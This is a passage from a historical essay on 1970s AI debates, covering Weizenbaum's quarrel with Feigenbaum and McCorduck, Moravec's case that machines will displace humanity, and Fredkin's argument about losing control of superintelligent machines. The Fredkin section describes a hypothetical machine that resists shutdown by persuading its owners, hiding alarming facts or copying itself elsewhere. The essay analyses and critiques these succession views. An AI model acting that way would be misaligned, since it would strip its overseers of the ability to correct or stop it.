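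Weizenbaum was harshest about money. He wrote that the Pentagon's research agency had spent about $500 million on computer research, and that this had certainly benefited "the artificial intelligentsia", his mocking name for the AI community. He doubted that it had brought the "major benefits for the whole human race" that Feigenbaum and McCorduck claimed, and he told students that their work would very probably end up serving the military. One of McCarthy's replies to Weizenbaum in 1986 opens by correcting the spelling of the name to "intelligentsia".

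Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied jokingly in an exchange with Weizenbaum published on December 8. They addressed him as an old pal, called him "the Torquemada of computing" after the Spanish inquisitor, and complained that he had been treating them as charlatans or archfiends for a decade. He had quoted at length their description of a "geriatric robot" that would never tire of an old person's stories. They now said the robot was an obvious sendup.

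The passage may well have been a joke, since its promise that the robot won't slip its owner "a little something to speed the inevitable" does not sound serious. But the mechanical doctor, which Weizenbaum had quoted alongside it, came with an earnest reference to studies of English patients who preferred a computer terminal, and an ordinary reader would have had trouble telling which parts were meant seriously.

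They also had a good answer to the quiz, which was to invite readers to substitute "reading and writing" for the computer in every passage Weizenbaum had quoted. Much of the world's wickedness depends on the written word too, and people have not given it up. The exercise shows that changing one term can make a sinister sentence sound sensible, so whether the quoted passages are right depends on what the computer is really like.

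Weizenbaum wrote that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years and had never, to his knowledge, quarreled before this book, and that he hardly knew McCorduck, who had interviewed him once. He was not amused to learn that the robot was a joke, because he believed that someone could and would build it, and that it fitted naturally into the world described in the rest of the book. He also noted that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had not answered his charge about sources. They had claimed that the last published work of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, was a long argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum knew of no such document and had asked them to identify it, but their letter did not mention it.

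## Moravec's essays on machines as humanity's successors, 1976 to 1979

Hans Moravec made the fullest case of the decade that machines would surpass and displace people and be their proper heirs. He set it out in four overlapping essays, which he wrote between 1976 and 1978 as a graduate student at Stanford. He signed all four, so his opinions can be read in his own words rather than pieced together from a journalist's quotations.

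Moravec's argument grew out of his attempt to program a vehicle to find its way around obstacles with a television camera. He explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) that the program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, and that he often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped. He couldn't reasonably try any idea that slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, because a run would then take days or weeks. He decided that a major reason for AI's disappointing progress was that its computers were up to a million times too slow.

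### The four essays and their dates

Moravec dated the earliest essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), May 12, 1976. It is about computer hardware and doesn't discuss machines replacing people. The helpers he thanked include McCarthy, the laboratory's PDP-10 computer and HAL-9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. His list of *Publications* dates the essay to May 1975, but that must be a slip, because the essay cites articles from the first months of 1976 and McCarthy's comments on it are in a file dated May 29 of that year.

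*Today's Computers* argues that machines will displace people. It is dated July 21, 1976, but the surviving text is a 1978 version and mentions a March 1977 chess tournament. According to Moravec's list, it appeared in the February 1979 issue of *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, on pages 59 to 84.

Moravec called *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), dated September 3, 1977, an "amalgam" of these two essays. Its closing section on the future matches the one in the 1978 text of *Today's Computers* almost word for word, so the argument for displacement existed by September 1977. It probably existed by July 1976, since he can't have taken it from *Raw Power*.

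The last essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), mentions a chess match of August 1978 but was not published until January 1982, in an anthology. So the *Analog* article was the only one of the four essays to reach general readers during the 1970s.

### A million times too slow

Moravec estimated the gap between computers and brains in two ways. One starts from the retina, whose wiring biologists understood fairly well:

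1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so an image has about a million points, or pixels.
2. A thin layer of neurons performs one simple operation on the whole image, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, so it performs about 1,000 operations on each image.
3. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second.
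4. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needs at least 160 seconds for one such operation, even with a carefully written program.
5. Human vision is therefore 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast as a PDP-10.

Moravec reduced his estimate by roughly a factor of ten because a clever program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He concluded that matching human vision would take about 100,000 PDP-10s. The estimate depends heavily on his assumption in step 2 that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

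His other estimate covers the whole brain. Moravec defined a device's "compute power" as log₂ *N* / *t*, in bits per second, where *N* is the number of equally likely states the device can move to and *t* is the time each move takes in seconds. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 can execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, so he reduced this to about 8.5 million.

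For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He called this about a million times the power of a PDP-10, although his figures give 4.7 million. He thought this agreed with his estimate for vision, because the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. If vision needs 100,000 PDP-10s, the whole brain should need a million.

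The agreement is partly luck, because an arithmetic mistake in *The Endless Frontier* had about the same effect as the tenfold allowance that Moravec left out of this version. He converted 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour, when the correct figure is 36 million. With a computer that does 30 an hour, the gap for vision alone is 1.2 million, not 100,000.

A bigger problem is that Moravec measured the brain by its components but the computer by its instructions. He recognized this, and calculated that if engineers could rewire a processor's 100,000 or so components for each new task, it could reach about a trillion bits a second, leaving the brain ahead by a factor of only 40. But rewiring takes much longer than programming. The factor of a million therefore mainly reflects the speed researchers give up by using a machine they can easily reprogram.

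### Ten years, or 2010

The price of a transistor fell 200,000-fold in 25 years, from $100 in 1951 to about a twentieth of a cent, as part of a calculator, in 1976. This was slightly faster than the trend Moravec assumed, a tenfold fall every five years. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as manufacturers put cheap processors into stoves, sewing machines and cars, and then tenfold over the following five.

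In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec estimated that a million of them, which would have cost $1 billion, could match a brain. He expected a boom in cheap processors to cut that price a thousandfold, to $1 million, by 1986. Without the boom, the ordinary trend would have reached the same price in 1991, only five years later.

Moravec then supposed that software would keep pace, partly because big computers make programming easier, so that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. After another 15 years, a machine equivalent to a human would cost about as much as a pocket calculator. He left "ten years" unchanged in the 1978 version, so a reader of the February 1979 *Analog* would have expected the first of these machines in 1989.

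Moravec was more cautious in *The Endless Frontier*. He wrote that $10 million would buy a scientific computer 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, and that 10,000 of these would match a brain. At $100 billion, he wrote, this was "an offer easily refused". He now expected prices to keep falling at the old rate, by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years, which would bring the cost down to $10 million at about the end of the century.

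Moravec predicted the programs' progress by analogy with evolution. By his count, evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach unintelligent vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach humans. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Another 30 years would bring "truly smart machines" by 2010.

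This argument is weak because the intervals are equal only for certain choices of milestones. The analogy puts the machines of 1980 level with early vertebrates, but a chart in the same essay puts the PDP-10 between a slug and a bee in computing power, and the Cray 1, one of the fastest computers in the world, at about the level of the bee.

Neither of Moravec's predictions came true. He based the ten-year date on hardware prices and an unsupported assumption about software, while 2010 was his rough attempt to estimate how long the programming would take. *Analog* printed the earlier date, although he had probably written the later one by the time the issue appeared.

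### Is hardware enough?

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"*, doubted Moravec's conclusion. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. He allowed, however, that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

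McCarthy also proposed a test based on Moravec's figures, which implied that a PDP-10 should need only about 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one picture completely. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 should take about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, though much more slowly.

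Moravec claimed that researchers already had "brute force solutions to most AI problems". McCarthy called this "simply false", and his objection is a good one, because by Moravec's own account the best vision programs could do little more than decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft.

Fast computers might be necessary to find the right program, because a researcher who waits 44 hours for each picture can't try out thousands of ideas. Moravec compared AI to aviation, where engineers refined their wings only after they had engines strong enough to get bad airplanes off the ground. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. He thought many leading researchers were too snobbish to accept this because they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. He thought others kept quiet about the shortage of computing power because they feared losing their funding.

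The comparison with aviation assumes that intelligence, like flight, comes in crude versions that engineers can improve step by step. Moravec's evidence was that evolution had produced intelligence several times. Octopuses split from our line before there were brains or eyes, yet he had seen a film of one working out how to uncork a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. This suggests that moderate intelligence requires no improbable leap. It gives much less support for the last step because, as he acknowledged, no other species has developed a technological culture.

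McCarthy was milder by 1986, when Harvard University Press asked him to review the manuscript of Moravec's book *Mind Children*. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), he recommended publication and called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", but he wanted Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking.

*Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) moved the date back by decades. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* gives it as 2040. According to The New York Review of Books, Moravec now called for a thousand times the power of the best existing computers, or a million times that of the computers used in robotics. The gap for robotics was therefore about as wide as in 1976. Moravec later explained that AI never had enough money for supercomputers. In effect, 12 years of progress had given the field cheaper computers rather than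 faster ones.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast that hardware powerful enough to match the brain would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. By 1998 he thought this would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). That was 100 times his original estimate of about a million PDP-10s, each of which ran at about one MIPS.

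| Year | Hardware for human equivalence | Human-level machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | a million PDP-10s, for $1 million in ten years | 1986, if software kept pace |
| 1978 | the same power, for $10 million by about 2000 | 2010 |
| 1988 | a million times the computers used in robotics | 2040 |
| 1998–99 | 100 million MIPS, cheaply, in the 2020s | 2040 |

If computing prices fall tenfold every five years, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold delays the necessary hardware by only ten years. But Moravec's date for human-level machines moved by more than 50 years. Misjudging the brain's computing power is therefore a fairly minor error in this kind of forecast, far less important than misjudging whether hardware is what limits progress.

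In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked why, if computing power sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers would reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If half the researchers lost their jobs and the rest got the money, that would happen in year 19, and with only ten researchers left, in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years. He thus conceded a good deal to Hanson, because his answer means that progress also depends on how many ideas people have time to try.

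Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress keeping up with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Other areas, Hanson suggested, might need knowledge more than speed. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and requires both. He had argued in *The Age of Robots* that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, which people and their ancestors have practiced for hundreds of millions of years. In *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000), he granted that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing".

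In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, since it is flat, highly optimized and does one job. He used the connections in the cortex to estimate the brain's power at ten billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina might be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, and that counting how often neurons switch is not a very useful measure of computation. That view is sensible, but it also undermines his own estimate of 40 trillion bits a second, which he had based on the number of neurons and how often they could switch.

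### The economics of displacement

Suppose that machines do reach human equivalence. In *Today's Computers* Moravec argued that they would displace people as follows:

1. A machine that is only as clever as a person costs much less to build and maintain. It works tirelessly, and engineers can specialize it for a job or a hostile environment.
2. Some of these machines will work as programmers and engineers, improving the hardware and software of their successors. Each generation will be smarter and cheaper, and nothing makes them stop at the human level.
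3. People need pressurized habitats in space, but machines can work in the open and turn lunar material into automatic factories. A society of machines can therefore double in size much faster than a human colony.
4. Societies compete, and those that can sustain the fastest expansion eventually dominate.
5. The first societies in space will include both people and machines, but as the machines improve, the people will become a "parasitic drag". Societies with more machines per person will grow faster.
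6. In the long run, the ratio of people to machines approaches zero.

Step 2 resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but Moravec's argument requires machines only as good as human engineers, provided they are cheap enough to employ in large numbers.

To support step 3, he compared the Apollo program, which put people on the moon for $40 billion, with the Viking program, which landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. In *The Endless Frontier* he added robot factories in the asteroids that would build more robots and factories. Their numbers would grow exponentially as long as they reproduced faster than they wore out.

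Moravec predicted that people would lose their economic role, their control over events, and perhaps their existence. In his argument, people would "simply be outclassed" even if the machines were benevolent. The argument does not require a dangerous computer like the one Minsky described in *Life*, or a machine with the wrong goal, like Wiener's bottle factory. If he was right, people would be marginalized even if researchers solved the problem of control that worried Minsky and Papert.

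### Must competition favor the machines?

The ratio of people to machines can approach zero without anyone dying or becoming poorer. If the number of people stays the same and the number of machines doubles every year, the ratio halves every year. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec accepted that humans "will not necessarily become fewer".

In the same essay he wrote that a small fraction of the asteroid factories' output could make someone "very, very rich". This implies that the factories have owners, and that a large number of machines per person is a sign of wealth. Moravec doesn't explain how the owners would lose their property. He may have thought that people can't keep machines much smarter than themselves for long, but that is a separate argument about control.

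The idea that people hold their society back also has a flaw. Suppose people consume half of what their society produces. If production grows a thousandfold while their consumption stays the same, their share falls to a twentieth of one percent, so a rival society without people would gain almost nothing from their absence. The share falls faster if the machines multiply faster.

People could also slow a society down by insisting on understanding and approving what the machines do. This delay would not shrink as the society grew, and it might well increase, because the machines' decisions would come faster and be harder to follow. A society that let its machines act without permission could then outgrow one that didn't. This seems to me the best version of Moravec's argument, but it implies that people would lose control, not that they would disappear.

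Moravec's argument assumes that nobody can restrain the competition. He wrote in *The Endless Frontier* that if the United States alone gave up technological development, it would soon succumb to Soviet military power or to the economic success of its trading partners. If everyone gave it up, by an "evil and unlikely miracle", he thought a disaster such as an asteroid, a deadly virus or an invasion from the stars would almost certainly destroy humanity eventually.

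Moravec argued only against stopping development altogether and did not address the options in between. Countries might agree to develop such machines slowly, or to require human approval for certain decisions. Good had similarly hoped to prevent conflict by putting a single machine under the United Nations. Agreements like these would be hard to reach and harder to enforce, but Moravec needed to show that they would fail.

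Moravec thought growth could save a civilization forever because larger disasters happen less often, so a civilization that grows fast enough faces a smaller risk in each period than in the last. If the risk is 1 percent every century, the chance of surviving forever is zero. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the risks add up to 2 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is more than 98 percent.

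Moravec's mathematics is right, but it doesn't justify hurrying. Most of the disasters on his list are so rare that waiting another century would hardly change the odds, whereas he expected machines to surpass people within decades. The civilization that survives in his argument is also not human.

### Why Moravec welcomed it

Moravec expected "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" to inherit the universe, and thought this might not be as bad as it sounded. The machines could preserve everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and could bring back a whole human community if there were ever a reason to. He argued that everyone has to die anyway and can hope to live on only through children and culture, so people should be happy to see their culture become as capable as possible.

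Moravec clearly describes machines as humanity's successors here. He also gave a reason to prefer them over people, which was that they would carry human culture further than people could. Ross Quillian gave no such reason when he told Darrach that his loyalties went to intelligent life in any medium.

In *Today's Computers*, Moravec wrote that a machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" preserve what people value. In *The Endless Frontier*, he wrote that such a society "will certainly" do so, but he gave no new reason for the greater confidence.

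The promise also fits badly with his argument about competition. Storing information about people may take few resources, but bringing back a living human community would use resources that could go into growth. A society that devotes much to restoring people should therefore lose out if competition is fierce enough to eliminate them. If competition is weak enough to allow the restoration, people may be able to stay in the first place.

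The comparison with children is also incomplete. People usually find comfort in leaving children behind because they expect the children to have good lives and to care about some of the same things they do. Moravec describes the machines as "bigger, more diverse and competent", but a conquering army can have all of those qualities without being an heir to anyone. He doesn't discuss whether the machines would enjoy anything, or whether they would continue human art and friendship after these stopped being useful.

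He later tried to fill part of this gap in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999). He expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and he wrote that they would learn human skills and "share our goals and values". If they did, the comparison with children would be much better. But Wiener thought it was difficult to get a machine to share human purposes. And even if the first machines did share them, the same competition that displaces humans in Moravec's argument would favor later machines that cared more about expansion.

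### Mind transfer

For people who wanted to take part themselves, whom he called "egomaniacs", Moravec had another suggestion. They could leave biology and become machines. He rejected genetic engineering, which he thought was only a way of building robots out of protein, a poor material for use in space. Moving a human brain into a manufactured body would not help enough either, since the brain would be no smarter than before. His solution was to move the mind into a computer, a little at a time:

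1. The patient lies awake, with a local anesthetic in the scalp, next to a powerful computer that has no program. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull.
2. The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons without damaging it and writes a program that simulates how it behaves.
3. Fine wires give the simulation the same inputs as the clump, so that the patient and the surgeon can check whether it responds in the same way.
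4. The surgeon installs tiny relays around the clump and hands the patient a button. Pressing the button connects the simulation to the brain in place of the clump. The patient presses and releases it several times and should notice no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next one.
6. When the whole brain is gone, the surgeon disconnects the old body and gives the patient a new one.

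In Moravec's scenario, the patient becomes a program without losing consciousness or even a train of thought. The person can then think a thousand times faster, keep a spare copy in case of accidents, and travel by radio to a waiting computer on the moon.

Moravec estimated that the brain has 40 billion neurons, which makes 400 million clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would take more than 12 years, so the surgeon would have to work on many at once. The patient could personally test only a tiny fraction of them, but this practical difficulty does not affect the principle.

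The button is a more serious problem. Moravec relies on the patient to report that nothing has changed. But if the simulation sends exactly the same signals as the neurons, the patient will say the same words whether or not their experience has changed. The test can show only that the program behaves like the clump, which will satisfy only people who already believe that a mind consists entirely of such signals.

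Moravec noticed that if the original is not shut down during the trip to the moon, there will be two versions of the traveler, with different memories. If both are the same person, it is hard to say which goes on living when one is switched off. If they are different people, a spare copy does not save anyone from death, but only provides someone very similar to take over. He wrote that frequent copies would make the idea of personal death "virtually meaningless", which assumes that a good enough copy is all anybody should want. He proposed that travelers could merge their memories afterward. This reunites the two versions, but it doesn't settle what would have happened to a version switched off before the merger.

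Moravec offered mind transfer to people who couldn't bear to be left behind, but it also would not guarantee that they could keep up. A human mind running on a computer would have to compete with minds that engineers had designed from scratch. To stay competitive, the transferred person would have to keep replacing old skills and memories with better ones from other people. Moravec expected this to happen and predicted that individuality would gradually wear away, writing that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy". In the end everyone would share most of their memories, along with those of dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid, in a single mind spreading outward from the sun.

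## Fredkin's view of AI as the next stage of evolution

Edward Fredkin also expected machines to succeed humanity. Moravec argued from economics that societies with fewer people per machine would outgrow the rest, while Fredkin reasoned that people would have great trouble controlling machines far cleverer than themselves. McCorduck published Fredkin's views under his own name in *Machines Who Think* in 1979, whereas the memo that McCarthy said he had written was private.

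### A self-taught programmer

Fredkin was good at making money from an early age. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006), he recalled that at 16 he got up at two or three in the morning to deliver newspapers by car and earned several hundred dollars a month. He left college after a year, according to an obituary by Alex Williams that Tsai (2023) quotes in *Edward Fredkin, RIP*.

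The Air Force introduced Fredkin to computers. It sent him with a group of airmen to test SAGE, a computerized air defense system, but the software was a year late, so the group was to spend that year learning about the new machines. Hagar (2016) writes that the world had only about 500 programmers when the SAGE project began.

In 1962 Fredkin founded a company that built programmable film readers, which let computers analyze pictures such as Air Force radar film. He became a full professor at MIT at 34 and directed Project MAC in the early 1970s. When he talked about what computers might do, he had spent most of their history programming them, selling new uses for them and managing research on them.

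Fredkin also believed that the universe computes. In *Programmer of the Universe*, the physicist Wolfram recalls that Fredkin called himself "the world's best programmer" to the end of his life and became convinced that he should be able to write a program for all of physics. Wolfram thought Fredkin's knowledge of physics was spotty at best and doubted that he had ever really learned calculus. Fredkin nevertheless taught a graduate course at MIT on "digital physics", a name he coined in 1978.

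The project led him to reversible logic, which loses no information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first input through unchanged and swaps the other two only if the first is 1. A second identical gate undoes the first, so no information is lost. The gate can still act as an AND gate. If the third input is set to 0, the third output is 1 only when the first two inputs are both 1. Reversibility matters for digital physics because the basic laws of physics don't seem to lose information either.

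A reader can reject Fredkin's theory that the universe is a computation and still take his views on AI seriously. The theory makes the difference between natural and artificial minds look less important, since brains and computers are both parts of the same computation. But it gives no reason to expect machines to surpass people, because a universe that computes could still contain programs too difficult for people to write. Minsky and Moravec expected intelligent machines without any such theory.

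### McCorduck's inquiry

McCorduck had been around AI researchers since 1960. For her book, subtitled "A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence", she interviewed the researchers and set their work in a much longer history, which starts with the hopes of the Greek poets and the fears of the Hebrew prophets. Her foreword to a later edition, excerpted in *The Edge of Chaos*, begins the story of the book in the early summer of 1974, when McCarthy made an emergency landing in a part of Alaska so remote that he couldn't radio for help.

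The table of contents shows her sympathies. She puts the field's critics in a part called "Resistance" and describes one of them, Mortimer Taube, as the "first extremist". She presents the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a committed man who finds only what he expects to find, though she adds that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same. She also blames "scurrilous publicity" for some of Shakey's fame, which is consistent with her account of Minsky's complaint that *Life* had misquoted him.

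The last part of Pamela McCorduck's book, "The Tensions of Choice", considers whether anyone should build AI. One chapter also asks whether AI can really be created, and reviews Weizenbaum's book and the responses to it. The final chapter is called "Forging the Gods". When Lex Fridman introduced McCorduck in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Pamela McCorduck*, he recalled a line from the book saying that AI began with an ancient wish to forge the gods. People with that wish hope from the start to make something greater than themselves.

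In the final chapter, McCorduck also compares AI with the theory of evolution. She considers whether the field's central claim, that a physical system can embody symbols, could be a key to understanding the mind, as evolution was to understanding biology. This is a comparison between two scientific theories, and it could be right even if no machine ever outdid a person. When Fredkin connected AI with evolution, however, he was talking about what would come after people.

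### What Fredkin told her

Fredkin made five claims about the future of AI, which can be arranged like this:

1. Intelligent machines will eventually have goals of their own.
2. It is very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it is far cleverer than its owner.
3. Pulling the plug will not solve the problem.
4. The machines will think so fast that they will have little to say to people.
5. AI is the next step in evolution.

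Fredkin predicted that machines would surpass humans and that humans would then lose control of them. His first three claims together make an argument for this loss of control. The fourth describes how people and machines would relate afterward, and the fifth places the change in the history of life.

### Goals and slaves

Fredkin's argument depends on the assertion that machines will have goals of their own. In a weak sense, a machine sets itself goals whenever it works out the steps of a task. A program that plans a route, for example, chooses the places to pass through. People don't lose control this way as long as the steps serve the purpose they gave the machine. Fredkin's argument requires machines whose final aims differ from what people want.

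In his argument, the machines might acquire the wrong aims without rebelling, just because people described the right ones badly, as the factory owner did in Wiener's example. A machine would then pursue a goal that nobody wanted it to have and that it hadn't chosen itself.

McCorduck later found another way this could happen. In *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of her 2019 memoir, she recalls imagining that AI would be free of sexism and other bigotry. "How wrong I was," she writes, because programs take on the unexamined assumptions of the people who make them. Her examples are loan approvals, welfare benefits and college admissions, not machines far cleverer than people, but they show that a program can work against what its designers would say they wanted long before it is clever enough to have goals of its own.

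The claim about slaves is more plausible than the claim about goals, but it also needs more support than a difference in intelligence. Slave owners were no cleverer than the people they enslaved, and kept control with weapons, laws and the help of other free people. A machine only somewhat cleverer than its owners might be controlled in the same way.

Guarding a prisoner becomes much harder as the gap in intelligence widens, because guards have to anticipate what the prisoner might try. A person guarding a far cleverer machine could block every escape he could think of and still miss the one the machine would use. He might also be unable to tell whether the machine's advice was honest. This is a good reason to expect trouble even if the machine isn't physically strong.

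But cleverer beings sometimes serve less clever ones willingly. Parents are far more capable than their baby, yet they spend much of the night tending to it because they care about it. If machines cared about people similarly, their intelligence would make them more useful and no harder to live with. To call a machine a "slave" is to assume that it wants something else. The whole argument therefore depends on its first claim, that machines will have their own goals, and a critic who rejects that claim has little reason to accept the rest.

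Wiener had warned people who wanted machines to be both completely intelligent and completely obedient that the two do not go together. Fredkin thought intelligent machines would eventually arrive regardless of what people wanted.

### The plug again

Minsky argued in *Life* that a country might not dare to switch off a computer it relied on for its defense or its economy. If Fredkin was right about far cleverer machines, a computer could be hard to switch off even if nobody relied on it. A machine that wanted to keep running, and that understood its owners better than they understood it, could foresee that they might switch it off. It could then talk them out of it, hide whatever would alarm them, or arrange to be running somewhere else.

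All of these require the machine to know about people and the world. A program could be unbeatable at chess yet have no information about its own power supply. So "cleverer" has to mean cleverer at nearly everything, including predicting what people are about to do. The machine also needs some way to affect the world outside the computer, though talking may be enough.

Fredkin's argument also has a gap concerning timing. People can switch off a machine while it is still less clever than they are, so pulling the plug becomes useless only after the machine has passed them and before they have noticed. If machines improve slowly, people get many chances to see what they are like and stop, but they may get none if a machine goes from dull to brilliant over a weekend. Minsky's argument about the off switch is also stronger the faster machines improve, but Fredkin's depends more on speed because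 he can't also appeal to what people would lose by living without the machine.

### Too fast to talk to

Fredkin's claim about speed is easier to check with numbers. Moravec imagined a transferred mind that could think a thousand times faster than a person. To that mind, a ten-second question would seem to last almost three hours. At a million times human speed, it would seem to last nearly four months. Two machines this fast could exchange a great deal of information while a person was asking the question.

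But a slow conversation need not be dull. People used to play chess by mail and stayed interested through weeks of waiting for a move. A machine could work on other things while it waited for the end of a sentence, or keep a small, slow part of itself for talking to us. The difference in speed would make people poor company only if the machine's goals gave it no other reason to care about what they say.

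Of Fredkin's views, McCorduck best remembered his idea that machines would find people dull. Four decades later she connected it with Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which the machines get bored and leave, rather than revolt or try to conquer anyone, and the people miss them.

Fredkin suggested that machines might lose interest in people and leave, or might keep them as pets. The first outcome would hardly be displacement, because people would still run their own affairs. As pets, people would lose control of their lives, but the machines would feed them, which suggests that the machines would still have some interest in them.

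Fredkin's machines could also stay and be indifferent to people. If they wanted the same land, energy or materials as people, they could do harm without hostility, as a farmer does to frogs by draining a marsh. Having nothing to say to people would not stop them, and it would remove one of the few ways people might have of persuading them.

### Is evolution a reason?

"The next step in evolution" can be a prediction or a recommendation. As a prediction, it means that machines will replace humans as the most intelligent things on earth, which adds little to the claims about goals and control. The phrase may also mislead, because biological evolution has no next step. Animals that leave more offspring become more common, and sometimes these are the simpler ones. Engineers design computers, so whether better machines replace worse ones depends on what people decide to build, at least until machines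 can copy themselves.

If Fredkin's view is read as a recommendation, it comes close to succession, the view that machines are humanity's rightful heirs. The obvious objection is that evolution gives nobody a right to replace anyone. Smallpox evolved too, and doctors did not wrong it by eradicating it in the 1970s. If machines displaced people through competition, that would show that the machines were better at competing, but not that the result was good or that people should have helped bring it about.

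An appeal to evolution also supports both sides equally. Natural selection produced people who want to live and want their children to live. If following evolution were a duty, people would have as much reason to resist the machines as to make way for them. Anyone who sides with the machines needs another reason, such as Moravec's claim that machines would carry on human culture.

Fredkin is not known to have answered this objection. He could have replied that he was only making a prediction. The objection would then not apply to his view, but his view would also give people no comfort about being replaced.

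McCorduck was sympathetic to the field, but the evolutionary view did not appeal to her. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, McCorduck (2015) lists several reasons people give for building AI. Some say they do it because it is there, like climbing Everest. Others, whom she calls "more mystical", think humans are "a mere step in the evolution of intelligence in the universe". That description fits Fredkin, though she doesn't mention him.

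McCorduck's own explanation was nearly the opposite of Fredkin's. "We long to save and preserve ourselves as a species," she wrote, and she argued that people were turning to their own enhanced minds because the gods had failed to protect them. Her view was much closer to that of Good, who thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. For McCorduck, a machine that replaced humanity would have defeated the purpose of making it. She also granted that the attempt could fail.

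### McCorduck's optimism

McCorduck had long been more hopeful than this. In *The Universal Machine* (1985), subtitled "Confessions of a Technological Optimist", she called the computer an "inevitable invention" that "liberates and magnifies" human intelligence. In her memoir she says she started as a friendly skeptic, slowly came to believe that AI was inevitable, and ended up fairly serene and optimistic, "along with some grave misgivings".

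McCorduck traces part of this change to an afternoon at Stanford in 1965, when she was showing the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov a program called Doctor, which imitated a psychotherapist, as ELIZA did. Yershov typed that he was tired from traveling. He knew he was typing to a computer, but when it asked about his family, he began to disclose his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and a group of graduate students stood around him, trying not to stare.

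Weizenbaum saw people respond to ELIZA in much the same way and concluded that such programs were dangerous. McCorduck wondered what a less sophisticated person would make of the program if a computer scientist could be drawn in so easily, but she "never thought it was wicked". She saw it as a connection between two minds, one human and the other something else. The program had essentially no mind, so Weizenbaum was more accurate on this point. But Yershov knew what he was talking to, which counts against part of Weizenbaum's explanation.

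In the memoir, McCorduck considers the worry that machines that don't think like us won't share our values. She replies that they might not, but that many humans wouldn't recognize "our" values either. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that all humans share the same values, but it does little to answer Fredkin's claim that machines will have goals of their own. People who disagree about religion or politics still mostly need food, sleep and other people, and none of them is a million times faster than the rest. Human disagreements already cause wars, so adding a more intelligent party with stranger aims is a reason for more concern.

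Her friendliness makes her a better witness to Fredkin's opinions than Darrach was to Minsky's. She didn't want to make the field look sinister, so she had little reason to exaggerate Fredkin's remarks about losing control, though she might have been tempted to soften them. In the memoir she mentions him briefly, between the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a billionfold increase in intelligence and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that learning to control AI is the essential task of the century.

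### Three great events

Fredkin also ranked AI with the largest events in history. In the Getty Images clip *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982*, he names three. The first is the creation of the universe, "obviously the biggest and most important event". The second is the appearance of life, which he calls an almost magical organizing principle. The third, "equal in importance", is the appearance of artificial intelligence.

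Fredkin presumably meant that AI was equal in importance to the appearance of life, since it can't equal the creation of the universe if that is the most important event. He left out the appearance of human beings, and seems to have counted human intelligence as part of the story of life and AI as the start of something new. That is a larger claim than calling AI the next step in evolution, which would make it a continuation of what came before, as mammals continued the history of vertebrates.

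The list also closely matches his interests. He told a journalist later in the 1980s that the three great philosophical questions were what life is, what consciousness, thinking and memory are, and how the universe works. Each of his three events corresponds to one of these questions. A physicist or a historian might have included the first stars or the start of farming instead.

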